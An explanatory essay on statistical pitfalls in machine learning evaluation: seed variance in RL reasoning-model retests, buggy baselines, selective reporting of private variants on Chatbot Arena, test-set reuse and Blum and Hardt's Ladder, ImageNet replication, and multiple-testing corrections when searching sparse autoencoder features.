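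*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested 23 of the resulting models, along with the models they had started from, under common conditions. The original papers had used different test software and settings, and had averaged scores over one to 64 answers per question. The retest used one software package and one type of graphics processor, with sampling settings tuned for each model. It averaged ten runs on the three smallest benchmarks, AIME'24 and AIME'25 (30 problems each) and AMC'23 (40 problems), all from American school competitions. Each of the ten runs had its own seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. On three larger benchmarks, the retest averaged three runs.

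The table shows how many percentage points some of these models gained over their starting models. R1-Distill is a family of small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions.

| Model | Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | RL on R1-Distill 1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| STILL-3 | RL on R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
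| II-Thought | RL on R1-Distill 1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| FastCuRL | RL on R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +7.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | RL on R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Light-R1 | RL on R1-Distill 7B | +0.7 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | RL on Qwen2.5-Math base | +7.3 | +0.1 | +10.0 | +15.1 | +17.1 | +14.8 |
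| Open Reasoner Zero | RL on Qwen2.5 7B base | +16.4 | +15.7 | +29.5 | +19.3 | +5.9 | +17.5 |
| OpenThinker | SFT on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +18.6 | +11.2 | +3.0 | +16.9 |

The creators of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three Open-RS models, none gained more than 3.5 points on any benchmark. They also found no significant gain for STILL-3 or Light-R1. They judged that II-Thought and FastCuRL had improved modestly but not significantly on AIME'25, and that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

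The division seems less clear in the paper's own results. The gains on AIME and AMC have standard errors of roughly 2 points, counting only the variation between runs. FastCuRL's gain on AIME'25 is 2.3 standard errors from zero, and FastCuRL beat DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks. STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors from zero, though it would not be significant after correcting for six benchmarks. The paper's opening figure makes the new models look worse than they are, because it compares their gains with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a new model's average can lie inside that spread and still be significantly higher than R1-Distill's, as DeepScaleR's does.

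The large gains from RL on base models held up, although Oat-Zero's gain on AIME'24 did not carry over to AIME'25. The SFT gains held up on nearly every benchmark. This doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because OpenThinker learned from R1's solutions, and R1-Distill had already learned from them before anyone applied RL to it.

Some of the vanished gains may have come from test conditions rather than chance. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. A new method will therefore look good if its inventors test the starting model under poor conditions. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (Ameya Prabhu also worked on the retest) examined seven popular RL papers, including ones that reported improvements from random rewards or a single training example. Most of the seven reported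 a score for the starting model that was well below its official or independently measured score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested correctly.

### Thirty questions

AIME'24 has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points. A score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%.

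Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the models' answers. They reported a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because random variation in the answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. In their main results, most standard deviations on AIME and AMC are between 2 and 9 points.

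They recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. This removes most of the noise in the answers and none of the noise from having only 30 questions. R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Treating the 30 problems as a sample of similar problems, its error divides up like this:

| Runs | Error from the answers | Error from the choice of questions | Total standard error |
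|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Bringing the error from the choice of questions down to 1.5 points would take about 600 problems.

When two models answer the same 30 problems, a paired comparison cancels part of this error, but the gain may still be specific to those problems. LIMR, another RL model, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25.

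Wang allows one exception to the demand for larger samples. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample of one, because the prior chance of success was close to zero. The exception doesn't cover competition problems that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

### An older lesson from games and simulated robots

RL researchers had encountered this problem before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm to train a simulated two-legged cheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a test of the difference gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

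That p-value is hard to take literally. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a valid test would produce a value this small in only about one random split in 600. The test probably exaggerated the significance because it covered the whole course of training, and neighbouring points on a learning curve are far from independent. Still, averages of five runs clearly could differ a great deal. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, their own included, used five seeds or fewer.

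Scores also depended on the code. Three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the cheetah task. Henderson and colleagues recommended many seeds, significance tests, bootstrap intervals and full publication of code and settings. To check statistical power, they suggested artificially raising one set of scores, say by 25%, and counting how often resampled comparisons detect the difference.

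Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how many training runs are needed to compare algorithms reliably. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, a benchmark on which most published results came from three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs and found that published median scores could be far too high or too low. The published scores ranked OTR above DER, for example, but DER may be the better algorithm. Using medians to determine which is better takes 50 to 100 runs, which most research groups can't afford.

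They propose ways to get more information from a few runs. To compute a confidence interval, they resample the runs at random within each game, recompute the overall score, and repeat this many times, then take the middle 95% of the results. They replace the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It ignores extreme scores but varies less than the median, so researchers can detect an improvement with fewer runs. They also plot the share of runs above each possible score, so that readers can see whether one algorithm is better throughout or only on a few games. The intervals worked well with about ten runs or more but were too narrow with three.

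### What each kind of repeat rules out

"Replication" can mean several procedures, each of which deals with a different kind of chance. Some researchers proposed fixing the random seeds so that others could reproduce a result exactly. Agarwal and colleagues objected that this doesn't show how an algorithm would perform with other seeds.

| What the researcher repeats | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
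|---|---|---|
| The same code with the same seeds | A misreported number | Every kind of luck, and any bug |
| The test of a finished model, with new seeds | Lucky answers | A lucky training run, unusual questions |
| The training, with new seeds | A lucky training run | Unusual questions, bugs in the code |
| The test, with new questions | A gain limited to the old questions | A lucky training run |
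| The training, on other starting models | A gain limited to one model | Bugs in shared code |

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, so their result for DeepScaleR shows that this particular model is better than its starting point, but not that the training recipe would produce another good model.

Chance can mislead researchers even when a model gets many attempts at each problem. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, gave an untrained model 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. In three evaluations, the model failed to solve 25, 21 and 22 problems. When the researchers pooled eleven evaluations, only 10 problems remained unsolved. A researcher who had trained the model between two evaluations could easily have credited the training with solving seemingly impossible problems that the model could already solve.

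Conclusions can also change when a model is retrained. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), about models that reason in Greek, repeated one training run three times with different seeds. Accuracy varied enough to overturn five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. The language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so three runs may be enough for some measurements but not others. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of how much a model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning was positive in two training runs and negative in a third.

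New questions also have to differ enough from the old ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that RL on a benchmark's training questions raised test scores nearly as much as RL on the test questions themselves. Holding back some questions from the same source may therefore be a weak test of whether a gain is general. Retests on new models may also give different results. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace conflicting findings about surprising RL results, such as learning from one example, to how well the model and the task match.

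### Retests from 2026

The largest correction in 2026 came from a software bug. Several research groups had proposed mixing SFT and RL in one training process and reported that this beat SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these papers used a faulty baseline. To save memory, training software processes a batch of examples in pieces and adds up the results before it adjusts the model. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, one memory-saving option silently dropped every piece except the first. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the bug weakened only the SFT-then-RL baseline.

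Two bugs lowered the SFT model's average score from 54.0% to 48.3%. The faulty version's score varied by only 0.8 points between seeds, so rerunning the same code would have given nearly the same wrong score. Limozin and colleagues caught the larger bug by comparing independent implementations.

With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2% for the best mixed method. When training started from a Llama model, the lead was 22.2 points. One mixed method remained ahead on benchmarks outside mathematics. The comparison is somewhat uneven. Limozin and colleagues ran their own pipeline with three seeds, but because of the cost they retrained only two of the rival methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers.

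Their result also weakens the 2025 conclusion about RL. The corrected SFT model was trained on R1's solutions, as R1-Distill was, and RL still raised its mathematics average from 52.2% to 57.0%, a gain far larger than the variation between seeds. On AIME'25, though, the gain was only 1.6 points.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (*DataFlex-RL*, 2026) tested refinements of RL that choose or weight the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 13 ways, with 12 seeds each, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Plain RL gained 7.76 points, with a 95% interval from 7.28 to 8.25. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting the model's answers clearly beat plain RL, and the selection method that led after three seeds was below plain RL after twelve.

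Three other methods adjusted the mix of mathematics, logic and science problems during training. Each beat a control with a fixed, equal mix by at most 0.61 points. But all three scored lower than the plain RL runs, which also used an equal mix. The two equal-mix controls differed by 0.77 points, more than any of the three gains.

Liang and colleagues avoid calling the refinements useless. The interval for the best selection method runs from −0.67 to +0.82 points, so the method could still add half a point. With the same variation and only three seeds, the interval would have extended about 2.9 points to each side, too wide to detect most improvements that papers in this area report.

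A few seeds can be enough when a gain is steady. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new RL method with a standard one, using the same three seeds for both. The gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. *SD-Search* (2026) reports that its method beat a rival by 2.4 points over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each method. It does not claim statistical significance, but it could have, since an ordinary t-test on those figures gives p ≈ 0.002.

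The later retests support RL more firmly than the 2025 study did, but give less support to the many refinements of RL. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### When a second training run costs too much

Training DeepSeek-R1 from its base model took about 147,000 GPU-hours, which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a small amount for its time. Running that training with twelve random seeds would have taken almost 1.8 million GPU-hours. Even experiments on old video games take a lot of computing. Agarwal and colleagues cite more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of some 50 games. Developers with that much computing power usually prefer to train a better model, so they seldom repeat frontier training runs.

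The least demanding substitute is to rerun only the evaluation, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did. This can't show that the training recipe caused the gain, but it may be all that matters to someone choosing which model to use, because they get that one model and not the average of the models its recipe could produce.

Another option is to repeat the training at a small scale and assume the large run would vary by a similar amount. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a programming score varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between seeds at 7 billion parameters and by 0.2 to 0.5 points at 32 billion. If larger models generally vary less between seeds, the small runs give a cautious estimate. But the variation depends heavily on the task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, reports standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points over three seeds,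 but 5.6 for one agent in mathematics and 6.9 for another in programming.

The first few repeats reduce uncertainty the most, so going from one run to three or five helps much more than going from ten to twelve. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simpler RL tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, argues that one seed is enough to measure speed, because repeated batches within the run show how much the speed varies. It rejects a 2-point accuracy gain from a single RL run, because one run can't show how much accuracy would vary from run to run.

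## Leaderboards and test sets used many times

A company about to release a language model usually has several candidate versions that differ in the last stages of training. Suppose it submits 27 equally good versions to a public ranking and publishes only the highest score. Each score has some random error. If these errors are independent, the published score will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value.

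Picking the highest score amounts to making 27 comparisons and reporting the luckiest, even though nobody ran a significance test. The published confidence interval doesn't account for this selection, because it is calculated as if the winner were the only variant.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score | Chance that at least one beats the true value at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|
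| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 10% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 92% |

In practice, the variants differ somewhat in quality, so the winner is probably both better and luckier than the rest. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The best of 27 observed scores will then be about 28 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is real, and the other half will disappear when someone tests the winner again.

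### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by popular vote. It began in 2023 as an academic project and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

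Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several sources covering 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many unreleased variants under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking and 16 on the separate vision ranking. Google had 10 from January to March, and academic labs had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then released a model that entered the ranking in second place. The paper discloses that eight of the thirteen researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

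The benefit of the practice is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent gains, about 50 points from 20 variants and about 100 points from only 10. The first implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second implies about 65. The simulated gain therefore depends mostly on how much the scores are assumed to vary.

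In a small experiment on the real site, they also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference.

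Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally strong variants should score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 should score about 22 points too high.

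Arena is right that the 100-point figure is weak evidence about its site. But the overlapping intervals don't refute the complaint, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors those that are high by chance. A few points can also change the ranking when several models are nearly tied.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena also defended the practice itself, saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match people's preferences. This is a fair defence of the real half of the winner's lead, but not of the half due to luck. Arena added that it publishes a score only for the model the provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, which is that providers can try dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished. Outsiders then can't correct for the number of tests, because they don't know it.

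The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had publicly offered to test unreleased models anonymously and share the results privately with the provider. Arena cited this policy in its reply but also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena did neither. It first planned that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a broader rule from September 2025, under which any model tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes. The current policy, in Arena's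 *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and sets no fixed limit on variants.

The label helps, but the policy doesn't say how many fresh votes are enough. If Arena pools the old votes with the new ones instead of discarding them, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones keeps 60% of the boost it got from luck. Scoring the released model on fresh votes alone would remove the bias, however many variants the provider had tried.

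### How a test set leaks without training

Unlike a leaderboard that collects new votes, a fixed benchmark uses the same questions for years. Developers test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. Even if nobody trains on the test questions, every score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. It targets contests like those on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions for a test set whose answers are hidden. Kaggle calculates a public score from one part of the test set during the contest, and uses the other part to decide the winner at the end. For a test with two possible answers per question, the attacker proceeds as follows:

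1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%. On new questions, the majority vote would still score 50%, because its only information comes from the scores on the original questions.

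The gap between 52.6% and 61% comes from using earlier scores to construct the next submission (adaptation), rather than only picking the best of a list fixed in advance (selection). With k submissions and n questions, the excess from selection grows roughly as √(log k / n), which is very slow in k, while the excess from adaptation can grow as √(k / n). The usual corrections for multiple tests cover selection but fail for adaptation, because the final submission wasn't on any list before the scores came in.

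When honest researchers keep the changes that raised the score and drop those that lowered it, they are following a weaker version of the procedure that takes majority votes of random guesses. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible bias from reusing a test set is smaller when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

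### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is a statistical gate, a rule that a result must pass before anyone accepts it. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and treats each submission like this:

1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden test set.
2. Compare that with the participant's best published error rate.
3. If the new one is lower by more than the margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
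4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Every submission that fails gets the same reply, so the participant never learns its score. With a margin of one point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, even over a million submissions. In the attack above, the random lists soon stop beating the previous best, so the attacker has very few lists to combine.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the published score stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. For a suitable margin, the distance is at most of the order of

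(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This holds however the participant chooses the submissions, even in a deliberate attack. With 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this bound by only about 11%. Under Kaggle's method of publishing every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase could make it ten times as large.

Halving the Ladder's error bound takes about eight times as many questions, whereas halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the eight to just under six by adding randomness to the algorithm. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if the participant fixes all submissions in advance. Limiting feedback can stop participants from tailoring submissions to the test set, but the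 best of many scores on the same data will still partly reflect luck.

A good margin is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each question, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. This corresponds to a significance threshold of roughly 0.15, which is lenient by the usual standards, and there is no correction for the number of tests. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test "primarily heuristic", but in their simulated attack this version kept the bias small, while the bias under Kaggle's method grew rapidly.

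They then reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, using its 1,785 usable submissions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. The few changes in the top ten were well within what chance could produce. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader.

A participant with a real but small improvement gets no immediate credit. Several small improvements can still add up to more than the margin, because each submission is compared with the last published best score. A more serious weakness is that one person can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

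### ImageNet and Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of ordinary use by building new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for about a decade. Models sort photographs into 1,000 categories in ImageNet and tiny images into ten in CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and giving the people who checked the images the same instructions.

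Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Random error can't explain this, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and confidence intervals of at most about one point to each side. But the order of the models hardly changed:

| ImageNet model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
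| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues found that later models lost less on new test images than earlier models did. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each point gained on CIFAR-10 to 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models would have lost more, because more of their scores would have come from that fitting.

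Recht and colleagues suspect that the models scored lower on new images because those images were harder. Several workers had judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to its category. The models scored 2 points higher than on the original test set when the new set contained the photographs that workers had accepted most often. They scored 12 points lower when the new set matched the original's acceptance rates. All the images in both new sets had correct labels. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that reuse of the original test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the models' ranking.

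Kaggle provides a cleaner test, because it usually divides old and new questions at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compares public and final scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by simple accuracy. In most of these, the average public score was within 2 points of the average final score, and the public score was about as likely to be lower as higher. Five contests had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets.

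Roelofs and colleagues did find some signs of the problem: significant differences between public and final scores were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and in the largest contests the gap was at most about one point. They concluded that reusing test sets rarely does much harm in practice, and questioned whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

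There are several possible reasons why the damage was so small:

- **Large test sets.** The old ImageNet set has 50,000 images, so a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models would be only about 0.6 points too high.
- **Similar models.** Models that fail on the same images share most of their luck. If the correlation between their scores is r, the excess of the best one shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it.
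- **Informal Ladders.** Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are, in effect, running their algorithm.

Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to optimize for the public score, because they know the hidden part of the test set will decide who wins. A company whose goal is a high public score doesn't have that reason.

The first explanation makes it risky to apply these results to language models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting through reuse, far more than AIME or GPQA Diamond contains. Even on ImageNet, the ranking was stable mainly because the models' scores were so far apart. PNASNet and NASNet-A were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one. Companies competing for first place usually have scores that are similarly close.

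### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder and on the Kaggle study, has since written a book about this puzzle, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), repeats the phrase in its introduction. Statisticians recommended locking the test set away, but researchers put it on the internet, where everyone could use it as often as they liked, and the field made rapid progress.

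In an essay in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that model rankings carry over to new data although scores don't. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 also tend to do well on ImageNet, and those that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, researchers can use a benchmark to choose which of two ideas to build on, but not to predict how accurate a model will be in use.

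Hardt thinks language models have undermined this stability in three ways. The first concerns training data. ImageNet models all learned from the same images, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web text that only their developers can inspect. One model may outrank a better one because it was trained on more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes briefly training all the models on the same practice material before comparing them. This requires access to the models' weights or to a training service, so outsiders can't do it for every commercial model.

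The second change is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, and the combined order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weaker models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, though neither A nor B has changed. More data wouldn't prevent this, because the example contains no random error. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders.

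The third problem is that models are becoming too capable for people to grade. Developers increasingly use other models as judges, but these judges tend to favour their own answers. A sample of human grades can correct this bias, as in Arawjo's method. However, Hardt writes that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

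## Searching thousands of internal features for a real effect

A leaderboard compares a few hundred models at most, while a researcher studying the inside of a single model may run tens of thousands of tests in an afternoon. Suppose the researcher wants to find which parts of a chatbot respond when it flatters the user. They run the model on 500 prompts that lead to flattery and 500 that don't, record how active each internal unit is on each prompt, and test every unit for a difference between the two groups.

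The units can be the network's own neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. These entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of politics.

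An autoencoder for one layer of a small model can have 32,768 features. If none of them was related to flattery, testing each at the 0.05 threshold would still produce about 1,600 significant results.

### Three corrections and six p-values

The six features below illustrate the standard corrections. They are listed in order of their p-values, with the limit that each correction sets for an overall level of 5%.

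| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.044 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, A to E are all significant.

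The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and only A passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%.

Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979. The researcher goes down the ordered list, comparing the first p-value with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. A and B pass but C fails, so the researcher accepts only A and B.

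Holm's limits get looser, but the family-wise error rate is still at most 5%. Suppose four of the six features have no real effect. When the researcher reaches the first of those four, all four are still on the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four has a p-value that low is at most 4 × 0.05/4, or 5%. Holm's procedure accepts every feature that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee.

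In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. The limit for the feature in place i is i/6 × 0.05. The researcher accepts the last feature on the list that is within its limit, along with every feature above it. Here that feature is D, so A to D all pass, even though C misses its own limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg calculation can be read as an estimate of the share of accepted features that are false positives. Six features with no effect would produce about 6 × 0.031 = 0.19 false positives at a cut-off of 0.031, which is 4.7% of the four features accepted. Moving the cut-off to include feature E would raise the estimate to 5.3%. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* points out that if no feature on the list has a real effect, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because every accepted feature is a false positive.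 The procedure gains power only when some features have real effects.

### One thousand features, fifty of them real

The corrections differ much more on a longer list. Suppose the researcher tests 1,000 independent features, of which 50 have a real effect of 3 standard errors. The measured effect of each of these 50 varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 1.96, the value needed for p < 0.05, about 85% of the time.

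| Correction | Limit for p | Real features found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 43 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | about 0.001 | 19 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 7 | 0.05 |

These are averages over many such searches. The Bonferroni limit requires a measured effect of 4.06 standard errors, which a real feature reaches only 15% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit depends on the results. It settles near 0.001 because about 20 features pass there, and 20/1,000 × 0.05 = 0.001. Holm's procedure hardly helps on a list this long, since accepting seven features only changes its limit from 0.05/1,000 to 0.05/993.

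Without a correction, more than half of the accepted features are false. With Bonferroni, the researcher can trust nearly every accepted feature but misses 43 of the 50 real ones. Which problem is worse depends on how the features will be used. A researcher who plans to examine each candidate by hand can tolerate one false feature in twenty, and would lose many real features by using Bonferroni. Someone who announces a single flattery feature and builds a monitor on it needs to be more certain that the feature is real.

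More data can make this choice much easier. With four times as many prompts, the real effects are 6 standard errors in size, so even Bonferroni finds about 49 of the 50. Running a language model on a few thousand more prompts often takes little compute, and when it does, doing so is better than switching to a looser correction.

### When features are correlated

The calculation assumed that features are independent, but autoencoders often learn several features for nearly the same concept, and features for related topics tend to be active on the same texts.

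The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the features are correlated. When tests are independent, Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary. For 1,000 independent tests, the exact limit would be 0.0000513 instead of 0.00005. Bonferroni misses more real effects than it needs to when test results are positively correlated. In the extreme case, if the 1,000 features consisted of ten identical copies of each of 100 distinct features, a limit of 0.0005 would be enough, and the researcher would find about 16 real features instead of 7.

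The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and many forms of positive correlation. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any form of correlation, but it divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. In the example, it finds about 7 real features, no more than Bonferroni does. Correlation also makes the false discovery rate harder to interpret, because the rate is an average over repeated studies. If false positives come in groups, most studies may have almost none while a few have many.

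Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, takes the correlations from the data instead of assuming the worst. Jacob Carlson is an economist and uses a language model's features to study what people write in surveys, but the statistical problem is the same. Each survey answer goes through a language model with a ready-made autoencoder. The result is a row of several thousand ones and zeros, which record whether each feature was active. Carlson then tests every feature for a difference between two groups of respondents, and sets the limit by a form of bootstrap:

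1. Subtract each feature's average effect, so that no feature has any effect left.
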